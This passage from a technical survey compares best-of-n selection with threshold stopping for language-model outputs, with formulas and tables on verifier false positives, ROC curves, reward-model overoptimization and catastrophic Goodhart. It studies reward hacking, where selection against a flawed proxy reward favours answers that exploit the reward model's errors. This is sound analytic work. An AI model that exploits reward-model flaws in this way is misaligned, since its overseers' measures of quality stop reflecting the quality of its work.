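From the weak model to the strong one, f grows about 21-fold, but the ratio of wrong to right candidates shrinks 81-fold, so the strong model's passing answers are more reliable even though its mistakes are much harder to catch. This estimate is rough because it treats all tasks as alike, but tasks would have to differ greatly to reverse the result.

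The reason f rises with capability is less certain. A likely one is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail completely, while a strong model's tend to be nearly right and fail only in cases the tests leave out.

For verifiers with graded scores, the rise in accepted wrong answers seems to depend mostly on where the pass mark is set. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those of an 8-billion-parameter one on MATH-500. At a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, as expected by chance. A fixed set of unit tests has no such pass mark to reset. With either kind of verifier, an error rate measured with one generator may be wrong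 for its successor.

The share of passing answers that are wrong also depends on how many attempts the search took. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to eight answers per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B and used a verifier that checks only the final answer. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail. Three mathematicians with PhDs then checked 100 passing answers from each group, without knowing which group an answer came from.

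| Attempts needed | Passing answers judged false |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 answers per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could easily be chance, but the increase from 28% to 49% probably isn't. "False" includes answers that reach the right final number through unsound reasoning, so these figures are higher than the share of wrong final answers. Two language models that judged larger samples found a smaller share of false answers, but it again rose from group to group.

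On any single question, a late pass is as trustworthy as an early one, because each draw is independent of those before it. But if the solve rate is unknown, a long run of failures suggests that it is low. Rao and colleagues assume that every solve rate is equally likely and that f is constant across problems, and prove that the expected chance that a pass is false rises with the number of attempts it took to get it. The same effect makes the newly added answers in the Llama 3.1 8B table less reliable at each step.

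### Verifiers with graded scores

Many verifiers give a graded score, and best-of-n returns the answer with the highest score. The pass/fail formula no longer applies directly, because the result depends on how right and wrong answers rank against each other. The standard way to describe this ranking is the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic).

The curve plots T, the share of right answers that score above a cut-off, against F, the share of wrong answers that do. As the cut-off drops from the top of the score scale to the bottom, the point (F, T) moves from the lower left corner to the upper right. A verifier whose scores carry no information gives a diagonal line, and a good one gives a curve that climbs steeply at first. A pass/fail verifier gives a single point between the corners, which is (0.05, 0.9) in the first example.

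Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the curve and the solve rate p together fix the accuracy of best-of-n on a question:

accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF,

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

The formula comes from working out how often a wrong answer wins. A wrong candidate that scores below a share F of all wrong answers wins if all n − 1 other candidates score lower. Each of the others is wrong with probability 1 − p, and then scores lower with probability 1 − F. It is right with probability p, and then scores lower with probability 1 − T(F). Adding the two cases gives ψ(F), so the wrong candidate wins with probability ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹. For a randomly chosen wrong answer, F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the integral averages this probability over F. The integral is multiplied by n(1 − p) because any of the n candidates could be the winner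 and each is wrong with probability 1 − p.

The formula behaves as expected in two extreme cases. If every right answer outscores every wrong one, T is 1 throughout and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the scores carry no information, T = F and accuracy stays at p for every n.

As n grows, ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ shrinks towards zero except where F is close to 0. Only the lower left corner of the curve matters in the end, and the limit is

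accuracy → pT′(0)/(pT′(0) + 1 − p),

where T′(0) is the slope of the curve at the origin. The slope measures how many times likelier a right answer is than a wrong one to get a score at the very top of the scale. With a slope of 20 and a solve rate of 0.1, accuracy approaches 2/(2 + 0.9), or 0.69. This is the pass/fail ceiling again, with the slope in place of t/f. The exception is a verifier that scores some right answers above every wrong one. The curve then starts above zero, and accuracy approaches 1.

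Accuracy at small n depends on other parts of the curve. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area under the curve, a common measure of classifier quality. Two verifiers with the same area would therefore gain equally from a second candidate, but their accuracy could still level off at very different values as n grows. Dorner and colleagues found a similar pattern on one grade-school mathematics question, where several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy with up to three candidates but differed with more.

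They tested the formula by drawing 1,000 answers to each of a few such questions from Qwen3 and Llama models. Other models from the same families scored the answers, and the predicted accuracies closely matched the simulated ones. The same answers supplied both the ROC curves and the simulated selection, so the match confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence of how well the formula forecasts from a small sample.

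Taking the top score can do better or worse than picking at random among answers that pass. As the number of samples grows, the success rate of random picking approaches the average precision above the pass mark, while that of taking the top score approaches the precision at the highest scores. Iyengar compared the two methods using Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86 to 93% of the time, against about 81% when language-model judges passed or failed each answer. On GPQA, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, against 46 to 49% for a single call to a judge.

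### When accuracy falls as n grows

Accuracy on a right/wrong question can also fall as n grows, even when wrong answers are not penalized. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the verifier's ROC curve is non-concave, meaning its slope increases somewhere from left to right.

The slope at any point on the curve is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones at that score, apart from a constant factor. If the curve is concave, this ratio never falls as the score rises, so a higher-scoring answer is always at least as likely to be right. The accuracy of best-of-n is the average chance of being right at the winning score. Drawing more candidates pushes that score up, so it can't reduce accuracy if the curve is concave. Where the curve isn't concave, some band of scores contains a smaller share of right answers than a band below it, and a larger n can move the winner into the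 higher band, where answers are less likely to be right.

Verifier error can mimic satisficing even if it affects only a few candidates at the top of the scale. Suppose that 0.5% of candidates contain a mistake that leads the verifier to score them above all others. Another 10% score just below them, and 80% of those are right. The remaining 89.5% score low and are nearly all wrong, and the overall solve rate is 10%.

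| Candidates | Winner has the flaw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 50% |
| 30 | 14% | 66% |
| 100 | 39% | 48% |
| 500 | 92% | 7% |

At 30 candidates, this verifier looks about as good as the one in the first example. At 500, it is worse than picking an answer at random, even though the average winning score has risen at every step. If the developers knew about the flaw, they could move those answers to the bottom of the ranking, and accuracy would approach 80%. But to find the flaw, they would have to grade some of the top-scoring answers, which would be rare in a small pilot.

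Accuracy can fall as n grows when the curve is not concave, but it does not have to. If the band of worse answers lies low on the verifier's scale, the winner seldom comes from it once n is more than a few. If average accuracy on a benchmark does fall, the verifier must rank a group of worse answers above better ones on at least some questions, because if the curve were concave on every question, accuracy would hold steady or rise on each one, and so would the average.

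This reasoning applies only when an answer's score doesn't depend on the other candidates. Majority voting doesn't meet that condition. Its accuracy on a question can fall as the vote grows simply because the generator's most common answer is wrong and a larger vote picks it more reliably.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early example of accuracy falling with more candidates in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a language model to score solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and returned the solution with the highest score. Accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to decline. They attributed the decline to the growing risk that a longer search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

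## Reward models whose scores diverge from true quality

When answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, a selector makes mistakes of degree, scoring some answers too high and others too low. The usual model of this is

proxy score = true quality + error.

The highest-scoring candidate tends to have both above-average quality and an error that raises its score, so its score overstates its quality. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. As n grows, the selected candidate's true quality may keep rising, level off or fall, depending on how the errors are distributed and whether they are related to quality.

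### Ordinary noise

Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of a score's excess over the mean is quality and half is error. The score's standard deviation is √2 times that of quality, so the top score among n candidates exceeds the mean by √2 times as much, on average, as the highest quality does. Half of that excess is quality, so best-of-n gains √2/2, or about 71%, of what a perfect selector would gain.

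| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The figures are averages, in standard deviations of quality above the mean. Under this model, the noisy selector achieves 71% of the perfect selector's gain, and both gains keep growing without limit as candidates are added. However, the noisy selector needs about 42 candidates to match a perfect selector with 10, and about 3,000 to match one with 100. For other amounts of normal noise, the correlation between score and quality replaces the 0.71.

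In the table, the gap between the winner's score and its quality widens from 1.09 to 2.29, but quality never falls. A widening gap alone therefore doesn't establish *overoptimization*, which means selecting so hard on the proxy score that true quality falls while the score still rises. Gao and colleagues derived the formula for normal noise, saw that under it quality rises whenever the score does, and concluded that something other than normal noise must have caused the falls in their own data.

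### Heavy-tailed errors

One possible cause is that extreme scoring errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) modelled selection as a random draw from all answers that score above a threshold, and derived how quality changes as the threshold rises. They note that this model could describe a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions. The model is also a fair approximation to best-of-n, whose winners mostly come from roughly the top 1/n of scores.

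They proved two results for errors that are independent of quality. The first covers errors with a very light tail, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding t + 1, given that it exceeds t, shrinks to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition. Under this condition, if quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected answers grows without limit.

In the second, the errors are *subexponential*, roughly meaning that when the sum of two of them is very large, nearly always one of the two is very large by itself. Their tail must also be heavier than quality's, by a factor that grows faster than t. Expected quality then returns to the average of unselected answers. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

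The difference comes from how an answer is most likely to reach a very high score. Under light tails, extreme quality and extreme error are both so rare that a high-scoring answer most likely combines a fair amount of quality with a fair amount of error in its favor. Under heavy tails, it is most likely an ordinary answer with a single enormous error. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the result, since the system does no worse than one that picks at random, but it gains nothing from the extra samples.

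Many quality scales have a maximum, such as full marks. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out the limits for such scales in *Whether or Where?*, again assuming independent errors.

| Tail of the error | Example | Average quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter than exponential | Normal | Rises towards the maximum |
| Exponential | Laplace | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Heavier than exponential | Student's t | Eventually returns to the unselected average |

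Accuracy reaches a true plateau when the errors have an exponential tail. Each extra point of error is then rarer by the same factor, however large the error already is, so beyond a certain score, a higher score gives no more information about quality. Suppose that right answers have quality 1, wrong answers have quality 0, and the errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale 0.35. Any score above 1 multiplies the odds that an answer is right by e^(1/0.35), or about 17. If the generator is right one time in ten, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 2:1, and accuracy levels off near two thirds. A pass/fail verifier with a 5% false positive rate produced the same ceiling earlier, but here the system compares finely graded scores and always takes the highest.

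In the heavy-tailed case, quality can return to the average very slowly. Gui and colleagues simulated Student's t errors, whose tails get lighter as their degrees-of-freedom parameter increases. With 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, quality rose and then clearly fell as the number of candidates increased to 512. With 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall. An experiment with a limited number of candidates can therefore fail to detect a heavy tail.

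Heavy tails are a worse problem for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. Kwa and colleagues prove that a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score while its KL divergence from the original model shrinks to zero, because very rare answers with enormous errors are enough to raise the average. By contrast, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

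### Errors that depend on quality

The main objection to these results is that real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. A reward model learns from examples, so it is probably more accurate on familiar kinds of answers than on strange ones. Kwa and colleagues accept that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice, and found that obvious ways of weakening it make the theorem false.

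Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores an answer perfectly if its quality is more than one standard deviation above or below the mean, and adds normal noise with a variance of 4 to the scores of all other answers. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. If all answers had this noise, the selected answer's quality would rise without limit as selection became stronger. But because only the middling answers have it, nearly all the very high scores belong to middling answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0, the average without selection. The correct value is 1, because the middling answers with the highest scores tend to be those near the top of the band. With either value, removing the errors on the best answers turns an unlimited gain into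 a limited one.

Best-of-n can also do worse than a random pick. Gui and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors are normally distributed but their spread varies with quality, the selected answer's quality approaches the level with the widest spread as n grows. A reward model that is least reliable on bad answers will therefore select bad answers if given enough candidates. Quality fell measurably within 512 candidates in four of the six simulations they ran with this pattern, and in the worst one it dropped 1.9 standard deviations from its peak. In one of those four, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

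Yano and colleagues give a rough formula for when the damage begins. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers are both normal, with wrong answers scoring lower on average but varying more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

n* = exp(g²/2h²),

where g is the gap between the two averages and h is the difference between the two standard deviations. With a gap of 1 and a difference of 0.3, n* is about 260. With a difference of 0.2 it is about 270,000, which nobody would reach in practice. A small change in the spread of the scores can thus decide whether anyone ever sees the decline. The formula ignores how common right answers are, and Yano and colleagues present n* as a crossover scale, not the exact peak.

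### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama outputs were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for the random sequences. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random sequences were heavy-tailed.

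Sampling can't reach the far end of a tail, so they also searched directly for inputs that Starling would score highly. The inputs they found scored only modestly better than normal text, and the Llama model would almost never have written them. If a system returned the best of these inputs 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 nats and its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

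These tests suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, because they measure the tail of the score, not of the error. Li and colleagues' finding that the upper tail of one set of scores was close to normal has the same limitation. The tail may also differ between prompts, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models it, so a reward model that works well on one prompt could fail on another.

Gui and colleagues tested directly whether correctness falls at high n. They used public sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks, four generators and a range of reward models. Such falls were rare and occurred only in code generation. With only 32 answers per prompt, though, they couldn't test what would happen at n = 1,000.

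In a second experiment, they drew 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. None of the accuracy curves clearly declined when the reward model saw both the question and the answer. When the Tulu reward model saw only the answer, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder to keep the input's usual format removed the clear decline. The unusual format therefore seems to have contributed more to the decline than the missing information did.

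If tails are mostly light, the declines other researchers have measured need a different explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those cases depended on quality, because answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model may also be worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models could instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

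The founding study of overoptimization, by Gao and colleagues in 2022, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model then generated answers to a wide range of instructions, the proxy picked the best of n, and the 6-billion-parameter model graded the pick.

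As n grew, quality rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over an unselected answer closely followed

R = d(A − Bd),

where A and B are constants for a given proxy. The researchers chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the result well. This makes it stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

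Ordinary noise would produce only the first term, Ad, because quality rises roughly in proportion to d when the noise is normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the second term to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues found that B shrank smoothly as the proxy reward models got larger, and they interpret this as a gain in robustness.

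The gain peaks at d = A/(2B). Gao and colleagues expected a larger generator to reach the peak sooner, but their 6-billion-parameter generator reached it at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one. The larger generator started from a higher level and gained less from selection. They tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that where the peak falls is a property of the reward model.

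The curve is very flat near its peak. If the peak is at d = 2, the KL divergence there is 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 candidates.

| Candidates | d | Gain as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 83% |
| 29 | 1.55 | 95% |
| 147 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1,080 | 2.45 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 81% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 66% |

The gain peaks at 147 candidates and then falls steadily; it would reach zero at d = 4, or about 24 million candidates. Between 29 and about 1,080 candidates, however, it stays within 5% of its peak. Someone who tested budgets up to 1,000 would probably report a plateau starting at around 30 candidates, and might wrongly conclude that the system stops looking once it has found something good enough.

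The study has three limits, all acknowledged in the paper. It leaves out any mismatch between human ratings and what people want. The proxies and the model used as the standard of true quality were closely related GPT-3 models, so they may share errors that a human judge would not make. The formula also can't hold for every n, because it implies that quality falls without limit as n grows, which is impossible on a scale with a lowest value.

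### How often the curve can turn

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The curve therefore has four possible shapes, and which one occurs depends on how quality changes with the score at the two ends of the score range.

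| As the score rises, quality near the bottom | As the score rises, quality near the top | Average quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls ("reward hacking") |
| Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises ("reward grokking") |
| Falls | Falls | Falls |

The theorem assumes that no two answers get the same score, that true quality is bounded, and that increasing n consistently shifts probability towards higher scores, as it does in best-of-n.

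These assumptions do not rule out a second turn in the accuracy curve. Suppose that answers are wrong if they score in the lower half or between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and right otherwise. Accuracy is then 49% with one candidate, 92% with five, 6% with 500 and 63% with 10,000, so the curve turns twice. The proof fails because it applies a standard result about sign changes to a function that itself varies with n.

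Gui and colleagues prove a version that holds, in which the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than a plot of average quality against score percentile. If quality never falls as the score rises, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows. A concave ROC curve gives the same guarantee for right/wrong answers. If quality rises to a single peak and then falls, the best-of-n curve also has a single peak. That peak may be at n = 1, in which case selection lowers quality from the start. The four shapes are therefore correct for a reward model whose plot turns at most once.

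If the curve of true quality against sample budget has a single peak, a measured fall means that larger budgets will only make quality worse. If we don't know that it has a single peak, the fall could be a dip, with quality rising again at larger budgets. For results averaged over many prompts, this depends on the average curve, which can have several peaks even if each prompt's curve has only one.

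The point where quality changes direction in the plot also determines how large n must be for anyone to notice. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models differ only in the top share δ of their scores, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of quality. A flaw confined to the top 0.01% could change the results by at most 1% of the range at n = 100, but it could ruin them at n = 30,000. Quality that plateaus up to n = 100 could therefore rise, fall or stay flat at larger n.

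### Plateaus set by the amount of preference data

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and this can limit the gain from selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. When K is the smaller term, drawing more candidates helps. Once K exceeds log M, the data are the bottleneck and more candidates add nothing.

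They derive the law from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality. For any selection method, a KL divergence of K limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The amount of data imposes a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. The system can at best pick the highest-quality answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of 2M normal draws grows as the square root of log M. They also construct a set of comparisons and a selection rule that reach the combined limit up to a constant factor, and show that the law still holds when the comparisons are noisy.

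The weakest part of this model is that it represents generalisation to new answers with a single number, the share of all possible answers that are relevant to any given prompt. A real reward model is useful only because it can generalise to answers that appear in none of its comparisons.

The experiments used a larger version of Gao and colleagues' design. Scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as true quality, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they found the value of n that gave the highest true quality and checked how the gain at that n varied with M.

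For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A statistical test could not distinguish between the √log M and log M fits at this size, but it favoured √log M for the two larger sizes when the labels were free of noise. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, the √log M fit explained slightly less of the variation, 94.7 to 96.3%.

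The data clearly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, and give weaker support to the square root. They don't test the other half of the law, how K and M combine, because the fits use only the peak over n. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit could come as much from more varied prompts as from more comparisons.

If the law is right, adding preference data barely moves the plateau, because going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about a quarter. A developer who doubled the data and saw the same plateau might well rule out the reward model as the cause, but the result wouldn't justify that conclusion. Very small datasets are an exception, since Gao and colleagues found that proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

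### Small average errors and large selected ones

A reward model can be very accurate on average and still fail under selection, because best-of-n can return an answer up to n times as often as the generator produces it. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worthless but gets a top score, and the reward model ranks all the others perfectly. It orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The last column of the table shows the selected answer's *win rate*, the chance that it is better than one fresh answer from the generator.

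| Candidates | Winner is worthless | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 90% |
| 30 | 3% | 94% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) developed a general theory of this problem in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They measure the reward model's mean squared error, ε², on the generator's ordinary answers, and compare the selected answer with what some better system would produce. The comparison depends on a coverage coefficient C, which is large if the generator rarely produces the better system's answers. (This differs from coverage in the sense of pass@n.) They prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall in average quality below ¼√(Cε²). With C = 25 and ε² = 0.01, that is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

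Best-of-n can match the best possible guarantee if n is well chosen and no answer is more than a fixed number of times likelier under the better system than under the generator. If this limit holds only on average, best-of-n falls short of the best guarantee even with the ideal n. In both cases, performance declines once n passes a critical value, because the search starts to find rare answers whose scores have large errors. Huang and colleagues tested several generators on grade-school mathematics problems with the OASST reward model and found that accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. They also designed a more cautious selection method that reaches the best guarantee and does not decline as n increases.

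In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the conclusion that best-of-n falls short. (Block is an author of both papers.) They argue that mean squared error is the wrong measure for a reward model. Doubling all its scores would change the error but none of best-of-n's choices. Developers also train reward models on comparisons, so it isn't clear that "true quality" has a numerical value. Sriraman and Block instead measure the reward model by its disagreement rate ε on pairs of ordinary answers, and the result by its win rate.

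With these measures, the shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

n·ε·log(1/ε) + E.

The first term is the harm from selecting the reward model's mistakes, and it grows with n. E is the loss from sampling too few candidates to match the better system, and it shrinks with n. Sriraman and Block prove that no method can guarantee a result better than best-of-n with the ideal n by more than a logarithmic factor.

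The two papers are consistent. Huang and colleagues' lower bound relies on rare answers that are enormously better than the rest. Missing those answers lowers average quality a lot but lowers win rate only a little, because win rate counts whether an answer beats its rival, not by how much. Which result applies depends on whether users care how much better an answer is or only which one they prefer.

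Measuring by win rate also makes the curve flatten early, even if quality is still improving. A perfect selector's win rate against a single fresh answer is n/(n + 1), which is already 99% at n = 100.

Sriraman and Block agree that plain best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. They instead choose a number M in advance, regardless of n, and return a random answer from the top 1/M by score. This method's guarantee does not weaken as n grows. With a large pool, the method amounts to setting a score threshold and accepting any answer that reaches it.

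## Stopping at the first candidate that is good enough

Threshold stopping, the simplest form of Simon's satisficing, draws candidates one at a time, scores each as it arrives, and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold, so it doesn't need to draw the whole pool first. A fair comparison with best-of-n should use the same generator and selector for both rules.

Besides its threshold, the system needs a cap of n draws, so that the search always ends, and a fallback for when the search reaches the cap without accepting a candidate. The system could then return nothing, which Iyengar counts as a failure, or the best candidate seen, as in the model that Aguiar and colleagues analyse. Mukherjee and colleagues let their batched systems return any one of the rejected candidates, and Rho and Lee suggest handing the request to a human.

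### The plateau that a threshold produces

Let s be the chance that a single draw reaches the threshold. For the verifiers described earlier, s = tp + f(1 − p). If draws are independent, the system makes draw k + 1 only if the first k all fell short, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ. Adding this up for k from 0 to n − 1 gives the average number of draws:

(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)/s.

Without a cap, a search takes 1/s draws on average, which is 7.4 in the earlier example with s = 0.135. Half of the searches in that example end within five draws, but about one in 18 takes more than 20.

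A verifier's errors can make the search longer or shorter. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran an uncapped search with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, it took about 6 draws on average with a perfect verifier and about 8 with an imperfect one, which accepted fewer answers overall.

The scores of accepted answers follow the generator's score distribution, cut off below the threshold. This distribution is the same whether the answer came on draw 2 or draw 200, so the cap on draws affects only the chance of finding an acceptable answer. That chance is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the chance that a single draw meets the threshold and n is the cap. When s is small, the chance of success is about 63% at a cap of 1/s draws, 86% at 2/s and 95% at 3/s. Raising the cap much further changes almost nothing, and true quality levels off at the average true quality of answers that score above the threshold.

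In the next table, scores have a standard normal distribution, the threshold admits the top 1% of candidates, and the fallback is the best candidate seen.

| Cap | Average score, best-of-n | Average score, threshold stopping | Average draws, threshold stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.45 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.67 | 100 |

The two rules are hard to tell apart by score when the cap, n, is about 100 or less. They return different candidates only if at least two of the n would reach the threshold and the first of these isn't the best. The chance that at least two would reach it is about 0.4% at n = 10. At n = 1,000 it is nearly certain, and by then the stopping rule has levelled off while best-of-n is still improving. Ordinary scoring noise would shrink the quality gains in both columns by the same factor, so the plateau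 would still be visible.

### Pass/fail scores make the two rules equivalent

With a pass/fail verifier, even this difference disappears. Suppose best-of-n draws n independent candidates and returns one at random from those that pass, threshold stopping returns the first to pass within n draws, and both use the same fallback if none passes. The two rules then have the same success rate at every n.

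Shuffling the n candidates before looking at them shows why. The first passing candidate in the shuffled list is a random pick from all that pass, which is what best-of-n returns. Because the candidates are independent draws from one generator, the shuffled list is statistically the same as the original, so the first passing candidate in the original list is right exactly as often as the random pick. Threshold stopping returns this first passing candidate without drawing the ones after it. Iyengar's proof does the shuffling by giving every candidate a random arrival time.

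The two rules return answers with the same distribution, so the answers have the same average length, style and mix of bugs, as well as the same accuracy. No measurement of final answers at a given n can distinguish the rules, however many answers someone collects.

For the earlier verifier, with p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| n | Success, either rule | Draws, best-of-n | Average draws, threshold stopping |
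|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 20 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 50 | 7.4 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 200 | 7.4 |

At n = 50, the maximiser uses 50 draws and the satisficer about 7.4, and both are right two thirds of the time. Their accuracy levels off at the same value because the precision ceiling limits both.

The equivalence extends to any score with a highest value that candidates can share, such as five tests out of five. If several candidates have full marks, best-of-n picks one of them at random. If none has full marks, it returns the highest-scoring candidate. A satisficer that accepts only full marks, and otherwise returns the best candidate seen, gives the same distribution of answers, so it can't be distinguished from a maximiser by its answers alone. Language models that grade answers from 0 to 10 often give tied scores, so this case isn't rare.

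If best-of-n breaks ties by taking the earliest candidate, the two rules return the same answer on every run. If it takes the latest, their answers can differ on a given run, but they are still right equally often. Their accuracy may differ if the tie-break depends on the answers themselves, for example if best-of-n takes the shortest.

Iyengar measured how much of the sampling budget stopping early would save on the CodeContests programming problems, with the public tests as the verifier. A planning method first chose which models to sample and how many times. One policy then used the whole budget on every problem, and the other stopped as soon as a program passed the tests. One budget unit covers one sample from an 8-billion-parameter model.

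| Budget per problem | Success, full budget | Success, stopping at first pass | Share of budget spent when stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.90% | 2.82% | 95% |
| 16 | 7.14% | 6.90% | 93% |
| 64 | 11.04% | 10.91% | 85% |
| 256 | 15.31% | 15.21% | 75% |

Stopping early saved 5 to 25% with nearly the same success. The small drops in success may be simulation noise, though success dropped in all four cases. Iyengar simulated the searches by drawing programs independently, using each problem's measured rates of correct and accepted programs. The result is therefore good evidence about the savings, but it doesn't test whether real candidates are independent.

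The savings are much smaller than in the worked example, where stopping early saves 85% of the draws at n = 50. Every model left most of these problems unsolved, and the tests rarely accept wrong programs, so most searches run to the cap. If 60% of a benchmark's problems get no passing answer, stopping early can save at most 40% of an evenly divided budget.

The saved draws can go to other problems. When Iyengar gave them to problems that still had no passing program, success at the largest budget rose from 15.31% to 16.03%. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to divide attempts among unsolved problems. On the hardest set, using a related model's past results to choose where to try next raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. The gain nearly vanished when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers, because a false acceptance removes an unsolved problem from the pool. With a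 shared budget, no problem has a fixed n, so average success can keep rising with the budget even though the system stops at the first acceptable answer to each problem.

### Graded scores and rejection sampling

When scores are finely graded, the two rules select differently. Dorner and colleagues compare best-of-n with *rejection sampling*, which draws answers until one scores at or above a threshold. This is threshold stopping without a cap. Each threshold corresponds to a point (F, T) on the verifier's ROC curve, where F is the share of wrong answers that reach it and T the share of right ones. The average number of draws is

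C = 1/(pT + (1 − p)F),

and the accuracy is

pT/(pT + (1 − p)F) = C·p·T.

Raising the threshold moves the point towards the origin, so the search takes longer. If the curve is concave, meaning that a higher-scoring answer is always at least as likely to be right as a lower-scoring one, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy. As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches the same limit that best-of-n approaches as n grows.

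Before that limit, threshold stopping has an advantage. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n when both use the same number of draws on average. For example, with a perfect verifier and a question the generator solves one time in ten, rejection sampling needs 10 draws on average and is always right, while best-of-ten is right only 65% of the time. Best-of-ten always uses ten draws, even when the first answer is right or all ten are wrong. Rejection sampling stops at the first right answer, so its short searches offset the ones that need more than ten draws.

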